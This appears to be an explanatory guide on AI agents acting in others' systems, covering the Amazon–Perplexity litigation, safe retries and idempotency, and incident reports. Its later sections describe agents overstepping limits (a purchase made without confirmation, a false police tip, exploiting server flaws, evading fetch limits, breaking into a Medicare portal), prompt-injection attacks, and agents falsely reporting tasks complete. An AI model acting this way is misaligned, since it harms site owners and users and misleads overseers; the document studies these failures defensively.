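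Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its servers without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage. Perplexity replied that its own computers had never accessed Amazon's systems and that any intent to access them was the user's. Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025).

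On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and vacated it on 4 August.

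The appeals court's reasoning depends on where each part of the agent runs, according to another law firm's analysis, Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for it to carry out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool, and that a tool is not a person who can break the CFAA. They were also wary of reading the law in a way that could make users criminals for shopping with an agent.

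An agent that runs in its developer's cloud is in a different position because the developer's own machine contacts the site. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections. The court limited its ruling to "access" under the CFAA on the facts before it and left other claims open. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

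On 10 September the court denied Amazon's request for a rehearing, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit is unresolved. According to Constantin, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun to block Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

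### Is the user's permission enough?

The argument for the user starts from people's freedom to choose their own browser. Perplexity told the appeals court that an agent shopping on someone's instructions acts no differently from a person using a browser (Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026)). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity, arguing in its brief that letting website owners police the tools people use would undermine competition (EFF, 2026). A shop has a motive to exclude an agent that ignores its advertisements or compares its prices with a rival's.

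Amazon answers that an agent's mistakes also affect the site. Kaba's letter cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection, in which text on a page or in a message makes an agent follow instructions from someone other than its user. The letter also lists the cost of tracing the assistant's activity. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon, in its request for a rehearing, argued that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' rogue actions. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon believes should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

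The security argument is a good reason for agents to identify themselves, but a weaker one for letting sites refuse all agents, since a site that can recognise an agent can also monitor it, limit it and block it if it misbehaves. Identification also makes a blanket ban easier, and as long as big sites respond with one, operators have a reason not to sign their requests.

Contract law may not settle this neatly either. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, worries that people could face legal trouble unless they check that they have permission to use every site they visit. He also accepts that server operators need the power to block attacks, though he expects them to claim it too broadly.

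In practice, the company in the delivery example needs the supplier's agreement as well as the user's permission. Even if no court would treat its agent as a hacker, the supplier could close the company's account, and the company would then have no way to order kitchen equipment.

### When the supplier refuses

An official API is the natural alternative if its terms allow agents and it supports changing delivery dates. The company should request a separate account or token for the agent, with only the permissions the job needs. The supplier can then see which changes the agent made and withdraw its access without locking out the company's staff.

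If no API covers the task, the company can ask for one, or for written permission to use the portal. A regular customer may get that with a phone call, but the developer of a consumer agent needs a partnership with each large site. Amazon's letter invites talks about partnerships, but its dispute with Meta suggests that such talks can fail even between companies that already do business together.

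The agent can also hand the step to a person. It can read the café's email, prepare the order number and new date, and ask a colleague to make the change on the portal. If the supplier bans agents altogether, the colleague also has to confirm the result, because the agent isn't allowed to log in and check. The agent should wait for that confirmation before it updates the customer record or writes to the café.

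Some tasks do not justify the effort of getting and keeping access. If an employee still has to log in, find the order and change it, the agent may save only a minute of typing, and the company may do better to leave portal changes to its staff. The agent's instructions should then explicitly exclude those changes, because an agent told only to get the delivery moved may try to work around a refusal of access.

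## Making each action safe to repeat, check and undo

An agent uses a supplier's portal to move a café's delivery from Thursday to Tuesday. When it presses Save, the page hangs and then shows an error, so the change may or may not have been saved. If the agent presses Save again, the supplier may charge its rebooking fee twice, but if it gives up, the delivery may still come on Thursday.

Programmers of payment systems and databases were making actions safe to repeat, check and undo long before language models existed, and most of their methods also work for agents. But some need help from the software's owner, and some work less well when a model has to apply them. In 2026 several research groups measured this by fault injection, which means deliberately making tools time out, fail or return wrong data.

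### The write procedure

The agent and its harness should go through the same steps for every change. To move the order from Thursday 10 December to Tuesday 15 December:

1. Read the order. It is due on 10 December and has not shipped.
2. Test the precondition: this is the café's order, and 15 December is free. If the order already shows 15 December, there is nothing to change.
3. Save a note of the intended change, with the old date, the new date and an identifier, somewhere that survives a crash.
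4. Send the change once.
5. Read the order again from the portal. A "Saved" message is not enough.
6. Record the outcome as done, refused or unknown.
7. Go on to the next change only if this one is done.

Ordinary code should do the comparison in step 5 where it can, because models often miss a wrong value that arrives without an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and ran them 1,920 times with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% when it had worked. Kraishan then told two of the models to check every tool result, but they still caught only about 60% of the wrong values. The study used fairly old models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may notice more. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia,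 2026) also found that when agents failed under faults, they mostly used wrong outputs confidently and without reporting a problem. The best of its five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios.

### When a write times out

A timeout means only that the harness stopped waiting. The service may never have run the request, may have run it and lost the reply, or may still be working on it.

Suppose that agents send 10,000 writes, that 2% of them time out, and that half of those had taken effect. That leaves 200 uncertain writes, of which 100 succeeded and 100 never ran. If every resend works, the choices come out like this:

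| What the harness does with the 200 | Duplicates | Missing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Never resends | 0 | 100 |
| Resends all of them blindly | 100 | 0 |
| Reads first, and the reads are up to date | 0 | 0 |
| Reads first, but 30 of the 100 successes are not visible yet | 30 | 0 |
| Resends all of them with a key that the service honours | 0 | 0 |

The key in the last row is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. Setting a date to 15 December is idempotent for the date itself, although each request may trigger another fee or notice. Postponing it by five days is not idempotent, and neither is sending an email. An idempotency key makes such operations safe to repeat. The harness attaches a unique string to the request, and the service stores that string with the result. If a second request arrives with the same string,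 the service returns the stored result without doing the work again.

If a service doesn't support idempotency keys, an agent can fall back on reading the current state before it repeats an action. This fails when reads lag behind writes, which is common because many services answer searches and list requests from a copy they update slightly later.

Reading before retrying also fails when the first request is still running. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of reading can solve this case. A policy that always finishes the job within ten minutes when the first request never ran must resend the request within those ten minutes. If the first request instead takes an hour, every read in the first ten minutes looks the same as if it had never run, so the policy resends it and both requests take effect. Reading is enough only if the service guarantees a maximum running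 time and the agent waits that long, plus the read lag, before it reads.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns this into a rule. A retry is justified if the service guarantees that the same key will not cause a second effect. Otherwise the agent needs proof that the first attempt has ended, had no effect and cannot have one later, and a search that returns "not found" does not prove any of these.

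### How agents handle uncertain writes

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and recorded every effect the agents caused. After a lost reply, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs. The two weaker models in the comparison duplicated it in 18%. But the strong models duplicated the write in 56% of runs when the request was still running, and in 74% when the network delivered the request twice, which produces no error for the agent to notice.

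In the original set-up, only billing and one social network accepted idempotency keys. Li then made keys available for every write that was not already idempotent. The table combines results from four models.

| Runs with a duplicate (%) | Keys on two services | Keys everywhere | Keys everywhere, attached by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the change | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Server error after the change | 21 | 6 | 0 |
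| Request still running | 61 | 9 | 7 |
| Batch half finished | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74 | 7 | 0 |

Almost all the remaining duplicates came from runs where the first attempt had no key. When agents repeated a request that was still running and reused its original key, none of the 432 repeats caused a duplicate. The harness should therefore attach a key before the first attempt, because adding one later does not protect the original request.

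Waiting was a good substitute for keys only when the delay was short and predictable. If requests took 90 seconds to land, a harness that waited two minutes before checking did everything exactly once in 99% of runs. If the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that waited an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys instead, the figure was 94%, and runs took a minute and a half.

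Client software often resends requests by default after timeouts and server errors, without telling the model. This is the most harmful policy, and it cut the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper that checks the outcome of a call before retrying it. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut duplicates in a customer-activation task from 72% to 20% of runs and raised success from 64% to 100%, with 25 runs in each group. But the baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking. Li tested a similar wrapper against baseline agents that were free to check for themselves, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77% with or without it. A developer who already uses a strong model can expect little benefit from such a wrapper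 unless the service also accepts keys.

Keys can still go wrong in several ways:

- The model may pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, a valid key and an invalid one. When the label on the invalid key was "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", it did so in only 10. The larger Sol and Terra models always chose correctly.
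- The harness may derive the key from the wrong things. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that compute it from selected input fields and return the stored result for 24 hours. If the café moves its delivery to Tuesday, back to Thursday and to Tuesday again on the same day, the third request could match the first and change nothing. A fresh key for each intended change, saved in step 3 and reused for every retry of that change, avoids this.
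- The service may implement keys badly. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that saved a record and then, because its database crashed, answered with an error. From the code, its authors concluded that a retry with the same key would have created a second record, because the service stored the key separately from the change.

An agent's developer cannot inspect the supplier's code for that last mistake, but can check for it by asking for a test account and sending the same request twice.

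### Which errors deserve a retry

An error from a busy or briefly unavailable server may disappear on its own. The usual practice is to wait one second before the first retry, then two, four and eight, adding a small random amount to each delay so that many clients do not all retry at once. If the service specifies a waiting time, the harness should use that instead. This advice comes from general software engineering, and the agent studies here do not compare delay schedules. Delays also do not prevent duplicates, since Li's automatic retries included delays and still produced duplicates.

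Other errors will recur however long the agent waits. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes this distinction even among rate limits, separating temporary limits, which pass, from account suspensions, which retries will not fix. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) collected failure reports from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and found that 91.3% of the failures it could classify lasted until somebody fixed them. The true share is probably lower, because people seldom report faults that go away. When the researchers injected faults in these proportions, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion.

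Agents can waste a whole run on such an error. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a user asked Grok 4.6 for the status of an order. The agent called an unnecessary authentication tool 18 times with the same PIN and was refused each time, until its ten minutes ran out. During the loop, the agent looked up the order and found that it had arrived, but never told the user.

The harness can prevent this by counting failures itself. Three or four retries are reasonable after a temporary error on a read. After a refusal, the agent needs to change the arguments or involve a person. Liu and colleagues' rule applies to any write with an unknown outcome, even if the agent has retries left.

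### When somebody else edits the record

Between step 1 and step 4, a colleague may cancel the café's order or move it to another day. The agent would then overwrite that decision using outdated information. Agents that work through the screen are especially vulnerable. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a short delay between looking and clicking can cause this kind of error.

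Many APIs offer a version check that can keep an agent from overwriting someone else's edit. Each record has a version number that rises with every edit. An agent that reads version 41 sends its change on the condition that the record is still at version 41. If someone has edited the record in the meantime, the service rejects the change.

A version check also blocks the agent's write after a harmless change, such as a new phone number on the order. A condition check is more precise because it tests only the facts that matter, which here are that the date is still 10 December and the order has not shipped. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared the two on a real database. When a simultaneous edit did not affect the agent's action, the version check still blocked the action in 80% of cases, and the condition check never did. Both prevented every unsafe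 write that the conditions covered. The researchers also tested five hazards that the conditions did not cover. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three. The version check is the safer default where the agent only has to read the record again after an unnecessary refusal.

The harness should supply the version number from its own record of the read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. When they used the harness's number, none did. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen.

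On an ordinary web page, the agent usually has neither check. It can reload the order immediately before saving, which leaves less time for the order to change unnoticed but doesn't rule it out.

### A crash after the second write

The café's request needs four changes in four systems, and no single transaction covers them, so their order matters. The agent should first read all four systems, then start with the portal, because the supplier can refuse and the other changes make sense only if it accepts. The agent should then update the customer record and the calendar, and send the email last because nobody can take it back.

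Suppose the agent changes the portal, sends the change to the customer record, and then the harness crashes. Its saved notes, often called a ledger, look like this:

| Change | Old and new value | State |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's portal | 10 December → 15 December | Done, confirmed by reading back |
| Customer record, version 41 | 10 December → 15 December | Sent, no reply |
| Shared calendar | 10 December → 15 December | Not started |
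| Email to the café | None → confirmation | Not started |

After a restart, the harness reads the customer record and does nothing in the portal. If the record shows 15 December, the harness marks that change as done and continues with the calendar. If it still shows 10 December at version 41, the first request may have failed or still be running. The harness can resend the request on the condition that the record is still at version 41, because only one of the two requests can meet that condition. If the record shows any other date, a colleague has probably changed it, and the agent should ask before doing anything else.

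Now suppose that, while the harness was down, the fitter who has to install the equipment was booked for another job on Tuesday, so the delivery has to move back to Thursday. The agent cannot roll back the supplier's system, so it needs a compensating action, a new change that counteracts the earlier one. Database researchers call a chain of changes with such counterparts a saga. The agent should again start with the portal, because the supplier may have given Thursday's slot away. If the slot is still free, the agent rebooks it and then restores the customer record, provided that the record still contains the date the agent wrote. The rebooking and the restoration are both new writes, each with its own key. If the slot is taken, a person has to choose between the remaining days.

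Compensation may leave traces, such as a second rebooking fee or a notice to the driver. Li counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it. Compensation can also be the wrong choice. If the only problem were an expired calendar login, undoing two correct changes would create more risk than it removed, so the agent should leave the calendar to a colleague and confirm Tuesday with the café.

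*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested ledgers by interrupting a harness at chosen points while it carried out tool calls that two models had proposed earlier. In 200 tests of crashes and repeated requests, the full system caused no duplicates, while three simpler versions each caused 117. Xu then removed only the step that checks the target system after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came just after a change, the harness could not determine whether the change had happened. Keys make a request safe to repeat, but the harness still has to check the target system to find out whether the first attempt worked.

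The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. That hardly matters for an agent that needs several seconds to choose an action, since even the slower test machine handled three per second. A more serious problem arose when the harness could not save its own records, because it then would not mark actions as finished, which left 75 of 100 unresolved.

### What the software's owner has to provide

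Half of these practices require little or nothing from the software's supplier. The others depend on features that the agent's developer can request but cannot add.

| Practice | What it needs from the owner | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before and after a write | A page or API that shows current values | Tests with agents (Li; Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues) |
| Idempotency keys | Support for keys on that operation | Tests with agents (Li) |
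| Version and condition checks | Writes that the service makes conditional | Tests on proposals from small models (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Ledger and restart | Nothing for the ledger, but a way to look up outcomes | Tests on recorded tool calls (Xu) |
| Growing delays between retries | At most a stated waiting time | General software engineering |
| Order of writes, compensating actions | A way to counteract each change | General software engineering |
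| Limits on steps, time and spending | Nothing | General software engineering, and single cases with agents |

A supplier that wants agents to behave well on its system could start by supporting idempotency keys. Li notes that MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, but only as a hint. The label doesn't guarantee that the service will handle a repeated request correctly.

### Descriptions and errors written for a model

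Developers or suppliers who write the tools can prevent some failures by how they word the descriptions. When Li removed all statements about read lag from the tool descriptions, the share of runs with duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was "not idempotent" did not help, and the share was 24%. A model can act on a sentence such as "new messages appear in search after up to two minutes", but it has to work out for itself what to do about the warning.

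Error messages make a larger difference. Zheng and colleagues blocked writes that had become unsafe and varied the error message. The models retried the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases when told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record, but in only 1.6% when told which condition had failed and what the current value was. These were small open models, and stronger ones may need less help, but the more detailed message adds almost no overhead.

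For the café's order, a good refusal would read: "Not changed. The order shipped at 09:40, so its date is fixed. Do not retry; contact the depot." From this, the agent can learn whether anything happened, why, and what could work instead. *Agent-First Tool API* also splits each write into a preview, which describes the change, and a separate call that carries it out. The harness can compare the preview with the user's request before the change is made.

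### Notes that outlast the context window

On a long job the agent may forget which changes it has made, because the harness shortens its history. A ledger solves part of this. LongHorizon-Harness, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, presented in August, extends the idea to the whole task and divides the work among three roles:

- A manager keeps the list of requirements and known facts, and chooses the next subtask. It cannot touch the computer.
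- An executor carries out that subtask, through the screen or the command line, with a fresh context.
- An auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. The manager marks a requirement as complete only on the auditor's evidence, whatever the executor reports.

The roles can run on the same model. Ma and colleagues compared the design with simpler harnesses:

| Tasks completed (%) | Baseline | Baseline score | LongHorizon-Harness |
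|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), Qwen 3.7-Plus | Claude Code | 69.7 | 77.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | Official run, one action at a time | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | One action at a time | 20.6 | 35.3 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparisons, because the new harness ran Claude Code as its executor, with the same model. In the OSWorld 2.0 rows the harness also gained a command line, which improves scores by itself, so not all of the gain there comes from the audit. The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as Claude Code alone on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. The study does not separate the effect of the auditor from that of the fresh contexts.

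In one case, an agent had to collect evidence from a network-analysis program, and a dialog stopped responding. With Claude Code alone, the agent recognised the problem but returned to the same dialog for more than 400 steps. With LongHorizon-Harness, the manager noted the failed attempt and the missing evidence, and later executors collected that evidence another way. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

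All these tests ran on machines the researchers controlled. On the supplier's portal, the auditor would need its own permission to read the order, preferably through a read-only account.

### Replaying a procedure that worked

If the company moves deliveries every day, the agent doesn't have to work out the portal again each time. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) stores the steps of a successful run with small pictures of the buttons it clicked. On the next run, it finds those pictures on the screen and clicks there, without having the model plan each step. Only inputs marked as variable, such as the order number and the date, can change. If a button has moved and the program cannot find it, a model locates it. If the whole situation looks different, the agent plans from the beginning.

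Zhao and colleagues saved procedures for 159 OSWorld tasks and replayed them at a different screen resolution. They compared this with a baseline, Synapse, which gives the model the earlier run as an example to follow. Both methods used GPT-5.5.

| | EchoPath | Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| Median tokens per task | 20,370 | 586,386 |
| Median time per task | 127.5 seconds | 315.7 seconds |

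Replay saved most of the cost and more than half the time, but it did not make the agent more reliable. About one in eleven stored procedures failed on the second pass, although all of them had worked once. EchoPath's check of the starting screen also accepted 11 of the 50 screens it should have rejected. A replay that starts on the wrong order could change the wrong delivery, so it needs the same reads before and after the write as any other run. The company should also expect to record the procedure again when the supplier redesigns the page.

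### When to stop and ask

The harness needs to enforce limits on steps, time and money for every run, because an agent may not recognise that it is stuck in a loop. *ChromaFlow* (2026) notes that retrying a permanent error uses up the budget without giving the model any new evidence. Ma and colleagues allow each executor at most 25 rounds and 30 minutes. The harness should reserve enough of the budget to check the last change and report, so that a run does not stop between a write and its read-back. Restarting a run should not reset the totals used so far.

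The agent should stop and turn to a person well before the limit if a write has an unknown outcome and cannot be safely retried, if someone else has changed the record in a way that affects the request, or if the remaining choices involve money or a preference the user has not stated. LongHorizon-Harness uses an "ask" state when the user can supply information or permission, and a "blocked" state when no permitted action would help. Requiring approval before a consequential change is a further safeguard, even when nothing has gone wrong.

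Agents can avoid some duplicate writes by asking an operator for help. In Li's tests, when the strong models had no way to read back the result of a write, they asked the simulated operator in 87% of runs where the write had taken effect despite the error, and they duplicated only 13% of such writes. When they could read back the result, they usually relied on what they read and duplicated about 30%. A harness can accidentally discourage asking. When Li's harness announced that it would check before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked for help in 3% of runs with a request still in progress, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The harness's check could not detect requests that were still in progress.

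The agent should base its final report to the user on the ledger. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. In the café example, an honest agent might report that the portal and the customer record show Tuesday, that the calendar change failed, and that it could not confirm whether the email was sent. A colleague could then quickly fix the calendar and check the email.

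## Limiting harm in other people's systems

The write procedure keeps an agent from making the same change twice, but it does nothing about a change that nobody wanted. An agent could rebook the café's delivery exactly once, read it back and log it correctly when the café had only asked which days were free. Unwanted changes have three main causes:

- **Mistake:** the agent misjudges what the user wants or what an action will do.
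- **Overreach:** the agent goes past a limit on what it may do, usually because the limit stands between it and the task.
- **Prompt injection:** the agent obeys text that an outsider has planted in what it reads.

The causes of harm overlap but need different remedies. A clearer request can prevent a mistake, but it won't stop an agent that works around restrictions or one that has started following someone else's request.

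### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for a total of $31.43 without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to request confirmation before placing an order. The company acknowledged the failure and promised to improve the safeguard.

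Operator treated a request to look as a request to buy, and Fowler's Instacart account let it do both. With no payment method on the account, the same misunderstanding would have ended at the checkout. A purchase also produces a charge that the account holder can see and dispute, unlike many other unwanted actions.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a July 2026 test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out sending forms. On 18 July Claude reached a police page about an unsolved homicide and used its tip form to report seeing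 someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. That limited the harm, but it also left the police with no reason to notice the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

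The false police tip looks mostly like a mistake. Filling in forms was part of the job, and the model failed to see that a false witness statement is destructive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model covers its safety when it works autonomously, but no set of tests or list of prohibited actions can cover every form on the web. A rule that Claude could fill in any form but submit only to listed test sites would have stopped the tip, even if nobody had thought of police forms in advance.

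Other cases that Anthropic disclosed at the same time are clearer examples of overreach. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool. The company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning working around a restriction when Claude cannot complete a task as given. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

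Anthropic is changing its training and has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of the actions happened during internal use, which the switch-off doesn't cover.

### The Medicare portal

In OpenAI's most serious disclosed case in Australia, an internal agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

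| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

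OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Most of the delay was on OpenAI's side. The evidence existed from the first day, but OpenAI found it only by searching back through billions of evaluation and training runs, then waited another four weeks before sending an email. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it waited about a day and a half. A company that sends an agent into a supplier's portal should have a named contact there and review the logs often enough to report problems soon after they happen.

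On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Twelve days later it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. The Australian government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

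### Why an agent cannot avoid hostile text

Prompt injection works because the model receives the text of a web page in the same prompt as the user's request. The harness can label the page as untrusted, and developers train models to respect such labels, but the model can still misinterpret them, just as it can misread a request.

The delivery agent's job is to act on emails like the café's request to move a delivery, so it can't ignore every instruction that comes from outside. It has to judge whether the company would want it to carry out each request. A fraudster could send an equally polite email asking to redirect the café's new oven to another address. Supplier notices, calendar invitations, attachments and any web page that strangers can edit expose the agent to the same risk.

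When Anthropic announced a browser extension for Claude in August 2025, it described a test in which Claude, while processing a user's inbox, read an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the extension's new defences and 11.2% with them. By that November, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in browser tests against an attacker that adapted its attempts.

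Even a low success rate per attempt can give a determined attacker good odds, because one success is enough. The relevant measure is therefore pass@k, where the attacker makes the k attempts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, also published in November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been over 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Newer models may do better, but to compare two rates, buyers need to know how many attempts the attacker had in each test.

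Injection does the most damage when an agent reads untrusted text, has access to private information and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Taking away any one of these reduces what an attacker can steal, though the attacker may still be able to trigger a harmful change. For the café, the harness could split the work between two models. The first, with no tools, would read the email and return only an order number and a date. Ordinary code would check that the order belongs to the sender, and the second model would make the change without seeing the email. But the second model would then miss a condition such as "but only if the fitter can come that day".

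### How often computer-use agents misbehave

OpenAI published a comparison in September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Its internal computer-use safety benchmark uses tasks "adversarially selected to elicit misbehavior", and a lower score is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Misaligned outcomes (%) | Without extra protections | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4 | 1.8 |
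| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5 | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0 | 4.3 |

Automatic review uses a separate check to approve or deny an agent's actions. Sol's rate fell by about four-fifths with automatic review, and Astra's fell by a quarter. Weaker models make more errors for a reviewer to catch. But some of the drop may have another cause, because OpenAI used a simpler harness to compare models from different companies and warns that error rates can differ in its production set-up.

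The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or runs, define a misaligned outcome or identify who graded the results, so these numbers are hard to interpret. If there were 500 tasks, the difference between 2.4% and 1.8% would be 12 failures against 9, which could easily be chance. If OpenAI chose tasks on which Sol had already misbehaved, Sol would look worse than it should compared with models that weren't used to select the tasks. The gap between 22.0% and 2.4% is large enough that Astra is probably safer than Sol on such tasks. But it is weak evidence of how often either would cause harm in ordinary office work, where most tasks aren't designed to provoke misbehaviour.

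RiOSWorld, a 2025 academic benchmark, has a more open design. Its 492 tasks cover web browsing, email, social media, office programs and the operating system. Some risks come from a user's harmful request and others from the environment, such as a phishing page. RiOSWorld scores separately whether an agent tried to take the risky action and whether it succeeded. A single rate would hide that difference. An agent that tries to enter a password on a phishing page but misses the field has caused no harm, but a model that clicks more accurately would have. The agents it tested are long out of date, but newer benchmarks would be more informative if they reported both scores.

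### What the safeguards cost

A safer model reduces all three kinds of harm, but a developer shouldn't rely on the model alone. Anthropic examined earlier incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. When it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were not simulated, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Even so, withholding a permission from an agent is a stronger safeguard than putting a warning in its prompt.

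| Safeguard | In the delivery job | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can change delivery dates, but not addresses or payment details | Set-up work, and a handover when a job needs more |
| Separate account | The agent has its own login to the portal | Another licence, and the supplier's agreement |
| Allowed destinations | The harness connects only to the four systems the job needs | Upkeep, and a failed run when the supplier moves its login page |
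| Preview | The harness shows the old and new dates before saving | An extra step, usually seconds |
| Approval | A colleague confirms any fee and the email to the café | Minutes, or a whole night if nobody is at work |
| Log | The harness records every action and reply | Storage of private data, and someone's time to read it |

Least privilege is usually the best safeguard for the effort involved, because after the initial setup it interrupts only the jobs that need more access than it allows. It also works against all three causes. An agent that cannot change addresses will not redirect the oven, whether the cause is a misread email, an attempt to finish a task or a fraudster's instructions. However, the supplier defines the permissions. If its portal offers only full access or none, the harness has to enforce the narrower limit by refusing to send anything except a date change. This is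 easy with an API request, which has named fields, and much harder with a click at a pixel position.

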